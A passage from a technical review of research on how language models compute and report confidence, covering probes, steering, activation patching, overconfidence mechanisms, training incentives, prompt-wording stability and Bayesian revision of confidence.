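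Seo and colleagues also traced which parts of the prompt influenced the rating. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, linked the rating much less strongly to the answer than to the question. The answer also had little influence when they measured how sensitive the rating was to each token. Across three models and three sets of questions, ordinary stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56, so it was hardly related to correctness.

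This is compatible with own-answer bias, because Seo and colleagues changed the answer but not its position, while the own-answer experiment moved the same answer from one speaker to the other. Confidence can depend on who seems to have answered and on how familiar the question looks, and still depend very little on the answer's content. For example, a model that gave 75% to any answer in its own turn and 50% to any answer in the user's would show a strong own-answer bias, yet its confidence in the four options would add up to 300% in its own turn and 200% in the user's.

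Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute such totals to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. In their example, a model gives 90% confidence that a certain actor was born in 1980 and also 90% that he was born in 1990. Suggestibility can explain why the totals exceed 100% even when the answers are in the user's turn, but it doesn't by itself explain why the totals are higher when the answers are in the model's turn.

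If ratings depend so little on the answer, Kumaran's "commitment" may also depend on it less than the word implies. His models always rated their own answers and then decided whether to commit to them, so the results can't distinguish willingness to commit to a particular answer from willingness to answer the question at all. One could test this by replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one before the rating and the decision. If the rating and the willingness to commit stayed the same, they would depend on the question rather than the answer. If both fell, they would depend on the answer, but it would still be unclear whether they fell because the answer was wrong or because it wasn't the model's own.

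## What the model represents internally and what it says

A model's stated confidence often fails to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but the model may still have the information to do so. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model has this information but fails to express it. The wider claim that models know more about their errors than they report rests on three premises: a model's activations contain information about whether its answers are right, the model uses this information, and some of it is lost when the model states a number. Miao and Ungar defend only the first and third, because they think the process that generates the text doesn't use the information.

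### Reading correctness from activations

To find out what a model's activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier like those Kumaran used to predict whether a model would abstain. The probe computes the weighted sum of activations that best separates a set of right answers from a set of wrong ones. If the same sum separates new right answers from new wrong ones, the activations contain information about correctness.

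*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared probes with the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence was near the maximum on 98% of the questions, and its AUROC was only 0.554. A score based on the probabilities of the first token reached 0.701. Probes trained on other questions reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and the token.

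That is a large gap, but a probe can score well without detecting errors. The lowest figure, 0.62, came from the last token of the answer in the model's first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words. Even the final word of an answer apparently gives some clue to whether the answer is right, perhaps because some kinds of answer are harder to get right than others.

Miao and Ungar's own probe can't detect errors in single answers. They had models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe on the models' activations to predict the share of right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the true share at 0.80. But the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe gave all 50 attempts the same score. The simulated estimator that used only each question's difficulty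 had the same limitation.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures how much activations help predict whether an answer is correct, beyond simpler clues such as features of the question and token log-probabilities. It uses models that run the same layers several times. The simpler clues together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, and activations alone with 0.683. Adding activations to the simpler clues raised the AUROC by only about 0.05.

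A stricter test in the same paper compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the probe can't rely on the question's difficulty. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.740 on 73 such pairs. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer reached its conclusion later than the wrong one 78% of the time, and the probe's signal followed this timing. The probe may have detected how close the model was to finishing. Length is a similar shortcut. In one comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

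Probes can also fail on new kinds of question. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia to predict their own success, the predictions ranked arithmetic questions well but were mostly too low. A probe also has an advantage over the model, because it learns from answers that someone has marked. If a model is bad at questions about opera, a probe can use the model's activations to identify those questions and learn from the marks that the model usually gets them wrong. The model can use this link only if it has learned it too.

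A probe of a model's internal activations does not always predict correctness better than the model's output does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe on Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, while the model's token confidence reached 0.62.

### Where the number comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request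 for a rating. If they already contain the model's confidence, the model must have computed it before the request.

The first method was *steering*, the kind of intervention that made Gemma 4 abstain more often in Kumaran's commit-or-abstain experiment. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for high and low ratings and added it to the model's activations at one position. Adding it at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it there lowered the rating. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect one token after the line break.

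*Activation patching* tests whether a single position carries enough information to restore a behaviour. The researchers took answers with high confidence ratings and replaced the activations of the answer's words with averages from other trials, which reduced the ratings to the lowest category. They then copied the original activations back at one position at a time. This restored part of the confidence at the line break and nearly all of it at the colon.

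To test whether the line break holds only the content of the answer, the researchers moved its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-rated one. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings did not consistently shift ratings in either direction.

Kumaran and colleagues also blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% for a control token. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Blocking the line break's access to the answer, in earlier layers, changed about 20% of ratings. These results suggest that confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But each block left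 most ratings unchanged, and with a longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no special effect. They think the information took other routes through the hundred or more tokens in between. They regard storage and retrieval as the main mechanism in these settings but don't rule out others.

The stored confidence reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, whereas activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers interpret the difference as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the stated ratings predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

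Probes could also read correctness at positions where steering had no effect, such as the token after the line break, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a different task, a probe on a model's final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time when the model had picked a wrong one from about 50 candidates.

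### Checking answers and declining to answer

If a model uses information about its errors, it should be able to catch some of them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Treated as a two-level confidence rating, these judgements have an AUROC of 0.65, worse than the 0.74 for the confidence it had stated earlier.

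Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would approve, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of the model's outputs and the answer's correctness reached 0.715. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has more information about its accuracy than it reports. But because all the answers in this comparison were wrong, the probe was predicting the model's verdict. Even a perfect prediction of that verdict would miss 68% of the errors.

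The second answers provide better evidence. Gemma replaced a wrong answer on 856 questions, and about a third of the replacements were right. Its stated confidence barely predicted which ones (AUROC 0.524), and the strength of its verdict on the first answer was about as weak a predictor (0.531). The probe reached 0.614, and 0.774 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, so it found information about the truth that the outputs lacked, though not much in Gemma. This information also seems specific to the task, because the direction that predicted successful corrections on trivia was unrelated to the one for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

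Patching showed that the model uses the activations at the line break when it checks an answer. Averaging out the answer's words reduced the model's d′ for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break's activations raised it to 0.89. Removing only the line break's activations did not impair error detection, because the last word of the answer carried much the same information.

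Confidence signals also affect whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B could choose one of four answers to a multiple-choice question or abstain. It abstained on 28% of questions without steering. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

However, the researchers built the steering pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The pattern may therefore encode a readiness to answer as much as an estimate of being right. The same problem affects their analysis of how steering works. It attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift partly by the probability of abstaining, which is very close to measuring the decision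 itself.

The accuracy figures suggest that the steered signal contained little information about errors. With the strongest steering towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest steering towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering changed only whether the model answered, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, not much below the 59.2% it achieved when steered towards low confidence.

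In the same study, researchers explicitly told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. It abstained more at higher thresholds, and both the threshold and its earlier token confidence predicted its choices. But it was far too cautious. When its token confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Stated confidence predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for token confidence, which agrees with the later commit-or-abstain results. The evidence that models act on confidence signals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those signals are accurate.

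### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced only that answer in the prompt with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They kept the cases in which the correction sharply reduced this preference.

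For these cases, they estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change. Keeping 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced more than 85% of the change. Removing the same connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the original preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, eight of the top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two.

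The drop in confidence could have occurred because the new answer was true or merely because it was different. To find out which, the researchers repeated the analysis on Qwen with other replacements. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers | Top-ten components shared with the first row |
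|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for it | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by a similar amount and involved largely the same components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Changing only the answer changed the rating, so the rating can depend on the answer as well as the question.

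Another explanation is that the model believes its wrong answer. If it takes Feilden to have been an architect, then "politician", "priest" and "board game" all seem wrong, and an honest estimate would fall for each of them. By keeping only cases in which the truth lowered confidence, the researchers selected questions on which the model probably held such a belief. Cases in which the truth raised confidence involved a separate group of components, with none of the top ten in common, and nobody ran the four replacements on them. The control therefore shows only that the components tested don't detect truth, not that truth has no effect on the rating as a whole.

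Changing the components reduced overconfidence. In Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the activity of the top ten components with a fixed average cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018. Steering them at moderate strength gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). By Murphy's formula, this means the fixed average almost certainly gave worse resolution than steering. This makes sense, because a fixed average removes differences between questions along with the bias.

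### Directions for correctness and confidence

Miao and Ungar compared the probe for correctness with a second probe that predicted the confidence a model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be correct separately from how confident it says it is.

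Two probes whose directions are at right angles can still give similar readings. For example, each probe might read a different activation, but if the two activations usually rise and fall together, so will the readings. Miao and Ungar addressed this by comparing ten directions for confidence with ten for correctness. The strongest correlation they found was 0.40, and after they removed all ten confidence directions, the correctness probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance. This model therefore seems to represent confidence and correctness separately, though not completely so.

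Stated confidence and the correctness probe, however, both concern the question rather than a particular answer. The prompt for stated confidence included an instruction not to solve the problem, and the probe predicted success over many attempts. Gemma's line break, by contrast, appears to store a judgement of a particular answer.

Miao and Ungar also compared the directions when the model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. The cosine between them, calculated here from differences between group averages, reached −0.63, whereas it was at most +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The different instructions must have caused the reversal, and reasoning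 may have had no part in it.

### Whether the findings conflict

The three main results are mostly compatible because they concern different quantities. The experiments on Gemma trace how the model's opinion of an answer becomes a number. The replacements in Qwen concern how that number relates to the truth when the opinion is mistaken. Miao and Ungar's probes compare how often the model answers a question correctly with a prediction made before it answers. A model could form an opinion while answering, store it and report it faithfully, even if the opinion is wrong.

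Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored opinion as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe it as a default towards high confidence in whatever the model has said. Zhao and colleagues also found little overlap between the components behind stated confidence and those that retrieve the fact, with about three of the top ten shared. The two groups studied models of very different sizes. Repeating the answer replacements on Gemma 3 27B, with right answers included, would help to decide between the two descriptions.

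The first of the three premises has the broadest support, although much of what probes detect may be the difficulty of the question. The second holds for confidence signals, but few experiments show a model using information about correctness that is missing from its outputs. The third is clearly true for models like Gemma 3 4B, which gives almost the same confidence number every time. The loss of information is less obvious for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, where stated confidence was nearly as informative about correctness as token confidence.

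### How training could cause the loss

After learning to predict text, most models are trained further with rewards for their replies. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly would get an average reward of 0.3 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing would be better even if the chance were 1%. If the reward for a wrong answer were −1, guessing at 30% would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining would be better.

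A reward for correct answers alone discourages abstention, but it doesn't favour any particular stated confidence. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model has a 30% chance of being right, "I'm 30% sure it's Canberra" and "I'm 95% sure it's Canberra" both earn 0.3 on average, so training doesn't push the model to keep the number informative. If the reward also reflects human preferences, and a slight preference for a confident tone adds 0.05, the second reply earns 0.35. Even this small bonus is enough to push the number up, because nothing else in the reward counteracts it.

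Such a bonus could damage discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose the reward includes a penalty equal to the squared error of the stated confidence c, and a bonus of b times c for sounding confident. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of these two terms is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² + bc,

which is highest at c = p + b/2. With b = 0.4, the model should add 20 points to every confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right gets 70%, and one with a 60% chance gets 80%, so their order survives. But confidence can't exceed 100%, and every answer with a chance of 80% or more ends up there. The model would then give the same number to answers that it could have told apart.

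The arithmetic shows only what these rewards would favour, and it is a conjecture that they produced the overconfidence of actual models. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human preferences made stated confidence worse, and models were often more overconfident after this training than before it. They suggest that later training may have strengthened the components they found, but they studied only models that had already been through it. They propose comparing successive versions of one model, which would test this directly.

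Miao and Ungar's figures are consistent with later training being partly responsible for high stated confidence. Before that training, average stated confidence across four benchmarks was 45% to 52% for Llama 3.1 8B and 60% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B. Afterwards, both averaged about 88%. Mistral 7B barely changed, with 54% to 65% before and 63% after. A steering direction taken from each earlier version also changed the stated confidence of the later one, so the training hadn't erased the direction that controls it.

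But the earlier versions were already badly calibrated, with ECEs on maths problems of 0.149 for Llama, 0.351 for Mistral and 0.360 for Qwen. Rewards in later training can't have caused this miscalibration. Expressions of confidence in human text reflect what the writers knew, so a model that learns to imitate them won't necessarily express confidence that matches its own success rate.

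## Changes of wording, scale and format

A self-report should stay the same when a change to the prompt carries no information about the answer. If a model is 90% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should report 90% whether the prompt uses the word "sure" or "certain". *Stability* is how closely a self-report meets this standard. Stable self-reports can still be poor, since a model that reports 95% for every answer is perfectly stable.

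When a model's confidence reports are unstable, the level of confidence can change, the ranking of its answers by confidence can change, or both. Suppose a model gives five answers, and an application displays only those with at least 90% confidence. The table shows the model's confidence in each answer under three wordings of the same request.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
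| Answer 1 (right) | 95 | 92 | 92 |
| Answer 2 (right) | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| Answer 3 (right) | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Answer 4 (wrong) | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Answer 5 (wrong) | 80 | 77 | 80 |
| Mean | 89.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Answers displayed | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

Wording B lowers every confidence by 3 points, so the application displays one answer instead of three, but the ranking and the AUROC are unchanged. Wording C produces the same five confidences as wording A but assigns them to different answers. The mean stays the same and the application still displays three answers, but one of them is now wrong.

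To separate the two effects, write the change in confidence for answer i as

change = s + rᵢ,

where s is the average change over all answers and rᵢ is whatever remains for answer i. The level shift s can't affect the order. Two answers swap places only if their remainders differ by more than the original gap between them. For answers 3 and 4 under wording C, the remainders are −3 and +3, a difference of 6 points, and the gap was 3.

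Anyone with a set of marked answers can correct a level shift by changing the cut-off, in this case lowering it to 87, but no cut-off can undo a reordering. A level shift can also damage the order near the top of the scale. Adding 12 points to every confidence under wording A would leave four answers tied at the maximum of 100%, and the AUROC would fall to 0.75.

### Rewording the prompt

Xia and colleagues tested stability in 11 models from five families, with up to 123 billion parameters. They varied the instruction to answer in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and left the question itself alone. Then they asked for the model's confidence. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidences across the ten prompts, averaged it over N questions and subtracted the result from 1:

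robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ SD(confidences for one question).

If the confidences from different prompts all lie within ε of each other, the score is at least 1 − ε/2, because their standard deviation is greatest, at ε/2, when half of them lie at each end of a range of width ε.

For stated confidence, the average score over four sets of factual questions was 0.986, which means a typical standard deviation of 1.4 points. A second test used the same instruction to answer throughout but varied the request for confidence in seven ways. The requests used scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and two lists of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The average score was 0.913, which means a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

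These results suggest that stated confidence is stable under some changes in wording. Rewording the instruction to answer barely changes it, and rewording the request for confidence usually changes it by less than ten points. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. A model's confidences under different numerical scales and synonyms correlated more strongly with one another than with those it gave as phrases, so changing the numerical scale probably preserves the order of its confidences better than switching to words does.

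Some of the 8.7 points come from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "almost certain" as 95% and "highly likely" as 90%. A model that answered "100%" to the five numerical requests and "highly likely" to the other two would have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, even if it meant the same thing every time.

The higher score, 0.986, was calculated in a way that makes the models' confidence look more stable. Xia and colleagues compared confidences only when the reworded prompt's answer meant the same as the default prompt's. This kept 64% to 88% of the prompts, depending on the question set. If only the default prompt was left, the standard deviation was zero and the question counted as perfectly stable. Rewording a prompt can also change the answer, and the score doesn't measure what happens to the confidence when it does.

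The averages also hide large changes on single questions. When asked about the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer under all ten prompts, but its stated confidence was 100% five times and 0% five times. The question wrongly describes 22 as the element's atomic weight (it is the atomic number), which may have contributed to the changes in confidence.

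The score also doesn't distinguish a change in level from a change in order. Wordings A and B differ by 3 points on every answer, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a robustness of 0.985. This is almost exactly the average Xia and colleagues found, yet two of the five answers crossed the cut-off. Wordings A and C would score 0.988, although they rank the answers differently.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also reports that a model's checks of its own answers depend on the wording in some settings, especially for multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but it compares only two wordings. Zhao and colleagues tried three alternative wordings on Qwen2.5-3B while studying the components behind its high confidence. Six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. But when they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, the model's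 preference for high numbers fell by 10.63 with "How certain are you that it is correct?" and by 3.35 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?". Wording may therefore affect how strongly the rating depends on the answer, as well as how high it is.

### Changing the answer's wording or its meaning

A model's confidence should usually change when the prompt asks about a different answer. Xia and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and comparing the largest group with the smallest. Their stability score is calculated like robustness, but across answers with the same meaning. Their sensitivity score measures how much more the confidences differ between the two groups than within the largest one.

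Stated confidence scored 0.98 to 1.00 for stability but only 0.03 to 0.08 for sensitivity. P(True) scored higher for sensitivity, at 0.18 to 0.28, and nearly as high for stability. Across all the methods and models, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.80. Methods that don't use the answer are automatically stable. A probe that uses only the question scored 1.00 for stability and 0.00 for sensitivity, as did the simulated estimator that was given only each question's difficulty.

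The small sensitivity of stated confidence also depends little on whether the two groups of answers differ in correctness. It was 0.089 when one group was right and the other wrong, and 0.084 when both were right or both wrong. The corresponding values for P(True) were further apart, at 0.347 and 0.231.

The sensitivity score doesn't depend on whether the model has more confidence in the right answer or the wrong one, so a high score may not mean that the model's confidence is well placed. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges, Llama 70B gave 100% confidence to "convex" and 0% to both "concave lens" and "concave", the right answer. It still got the maximum score for stability and for sensitivity on this question.

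### A small test of newer models

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together. In separate calls, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was right, then asked again with a paraphrase of that request and with a version that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong.

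Compared with the original separate request, the two variants changed confidence by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average. Between four and nine of the 99 answers crossed an 80% cut-off. The effect was about as large as in the tests by Xia and colleagues, and most decisions based on the cut-off would again have been the same.

Asking DeepSeek for its confidence in a separate call, rather than along with the answer, mainly lowered the confidence it reported. That confidence averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were right. The ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.133, while the AUROC changed much less, from 0.956 to 0.920.

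The effect on the ranking is harder to judge because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two variants lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Moving a single error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.125 for Sonnet, more than any of these differences.

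Meyer and colleagues didn't repeat the original request as a control. DeepSeek ran without sampling randomness, so its changes probably come from the wording. Sonnet ran with the provider's default settings, so some of its changes may be ordinary variation between replies.

### The numerical scale

In most studies, models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and no other scale is tested. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) compared this scale with others in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using questions about general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The instructions always defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

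On the usual 0-to-100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Answers with the same number are tied, so using so few numbers limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

The models also favoured round numbers on scales where there was less reason to use them. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 values are multiples of five, but multiples of five made up at least 58% of every model's reports. Many reports were outside the scale, including 21% of those from Qwen3-30B. Dai and Wang suspect that the models favour numbers that are common in their training text. In two models whose token probabilities were available, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability assigned to the most likely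 numbers on the usual scale.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. That scale gave the highest average on their measure of metacognitive efficiency across the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B.

| Scale | Metacognitive efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

The improvement over the usual scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3. The number of levels can't fully explain this, because 0–100 in steps of five has 21 levels, the same number as 0–20. But the models spread their reports more evenly over the shorter scale. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's reports went from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven. This reduces ties, which helps if the finer distinctions are related to correctness.

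Discrimination may not have improved. Efficiency is the ratio meta-d′/d′, but Dai and Wang computed both quantities from the shares of right and wrong answers whose confidence exceeded a cut-off. Their ratio therefore doesn't remove the effect of ability, for the reason Cacioli gave about open-ended questions.

The measured efficiency also depends on how high the reported confidence is, because it uses cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2's most common report, 95, becomes 0.95 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, which is above the 0.9 cut-off. On a scale of 60 to 100, it becomes (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875, which is below it. If GPT-5.2 gave each answer the same number on both scales, the AUROC would be identical, but the measured efficiency could still change.

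Dai and Wang found that efficiency fell sharply on the 60–100 scale, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. Some of this drop may reflect a real loss in how well the confidence reports rank the answers, because the reports were closer together. The central 90% of them covered about 12 units on the usual scale and fewer than 3 on the 60–100 scale. The AUROC on the 60–100 scale would show whether the ranking got worse, but Dai and Wang give the AUROC only for the usual scale.

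The accuracies are also suspiciously low. GPT-5.2 got 78% on the school maths problems of GSM8K and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75%, whereas Xiong and colleagues recorded 93.6% for GPT-4 in 2023. The marking program may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, which would distort any measure of discrimination. The clustering on round numbers is the study's firmest result, because it doesn't depend on how the answers were marked.

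The examples in a prompt may also influence the confidence scores a model gives. *Beyond 0–100* used no examples, but *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that show a model two sample answers with confidence scores. After trying several pairs of scores, the researchers chose 5 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 5 for another.

### Token confidence also depends on the prompt

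Kim and Kang show that a model's token confidence in an answer can change with the text before it, although researchers often treat it as a fixed property of the answer when comparing it with stated confidence. Kim and Kang asked their five open models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed, and computed the answer's token confidence after different preceding texts. They measured token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

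The table gives averages over the five models and four sets of questions. Each row after the first adds something to the prompt, and the last row uses the prompt the models were given when they produced their answers.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with the reply starting "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
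| Also an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Also the rest of the original instructions, except the request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Also the request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give a short guess changed both level and order the most, probably because chat models tend to reply in full sentences. After a plain question, "Canberra" may be an improbable first word even if the model gives other cities little probability. Token confidence then partly measures how well the answer fits the expected style. Asking for a probability raised the level by another 7 points but left the order almost unchanged. The size of each effect depends on the sequence in which the parts of the prompt are added.

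Over the same range of prompts, the average ECE hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the errors happened to be about the same size on average, though mostly in opposite directions. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the plain question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

The prompt also determines which kind of confidence looks better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which was 0.134 higher than token confidence when Kim and Kang used the plain question and 0.055 lower when they used the original prompt. They found the same kind of shift in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

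This weakens any study that uses token confidence as a neutral measure of what a model knows, including Kumaran's attempt to separate evidence from readiness to commit. However, his models chose among lettered options, and the effect seems smaller in that format. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average, partly because even their plainest prompt asked for just a letter.

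A developer who sets a cut-off for token confidence under one prompt can't rely on it under another. Token confidence also depends on which prompt produced the answer. Under the original prompt, an answer the model had produced with that prompt received 0.187 more token confidence than its answer to the same question from a different prompt. When both answers were scored after the plain question, their token confidence differed by only 0.008.

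### Two spellings of one answer

Stated confidence has a similar weakness when a model rates an answer supplied by someone else. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang found an average gap of 11.4 points in confidence between two accepted forms of the same answer, although both are correct and should be rated equally. That average includes cases where the two forms were identical. Where they differed, the gap was 15.2 points.

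The main form matched the wording of the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, and the alternative in 18%. The models may therefore be responding to how familiar the wording is. This would explain why Xia and colleagues found judgements so stable across answers with the same meaning, since the models had written all of those answers themselves.

Unlike a change to the request, an unusual spelling affects only the answer that contains it, so it can change how the answers rank. The models already barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones, so a right answer in an unfamiliar form could easily rank below a wrong one in a familiar form. This problem is more likely when a model checks answers from another model or a person than when it rates its own.

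### Effects beside ordinary variation

Kim and Kang had two controls similar to repeating the same request, which shows how much confidence varies when nothing has changed. When they gave a model its own answer back and asked for its confidence again, average confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any combination of model and question set. Where the two accepted spellings were identical, the difference was 0.2 points. The effect of spelling is many times larger than either of these changes but smaller than the own-answer bias, which averaged 16 to 27 points depending on the method.

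The models ran without sampling randomness, so the relevant uncertainty for token confidence comes from the choice of questions. Kim and Kang estimated it by repeatedly resampling the answers in their data and recalculating the results. The AUROC gap changed in the same direction between the plain question and the original prompt in all 20 combinations, and the change was clearly different from zero in 17. This reordering is therefore much better established than the one in Meyer and colleagues' small test.

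Dai and Wang found that, on general-knowledge questions, raising the sampling randomness from zero to a standard amount lowered GPT-5.2's efficiency by 0.03. Swapping the meanings of the two ends of the scale also lowered it by 0.03. Telling the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster lowered it by 0.01, but this test covered only one persona, one model and one set of questions. The gain from the 0–20 scale was 0.03 for GPT-5.2, no larger than the effect of sampling randomness. For Llama 4 Maverick the gain was 0.07, about twice the effect of randomness.

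Changing the language or the order of the options could have larger effects. Xia and colleagues used only English questions, as did Kim and Kang. Kim and Kang shuffled the SciQ options once and kept that order, so their multiple-choice results don't show what reordering would do.

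## Degraded evidence, disagreement and persuasion

Some changes to a model's input should change its confidence. A blurred photograph gives the model less information, and a user's objection may be a sign that its answer is wrong, whereas rewording a question provides no evidence about the answer. How much the model's confidence should change depends on how closely the change in input is linked to error.

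### The standard for rational revision

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of an answer, the user replies, "I think that's wrong," and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Of 100 such answers, users object to 16 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. So 16 of the 28 disputed answers are right, and the model's confidence should fall to 57%. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, the objection carries no information and confidence should stay at 80%.

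Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds after = odds before × P(reply | answer right) / P(reply | answer wrong).

In the example, an objection lowers the odds from 4 to 4 × 0.2/0.6 = 4/3, which is a confidence of 57%. Users let 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass, so confidence should rise to 89% when nobody objects. The average of 57% and 89%, weighted by how often each case occurs, is the original 80%. A model whose confidence falls whether or not users object is therefore not following the rule.

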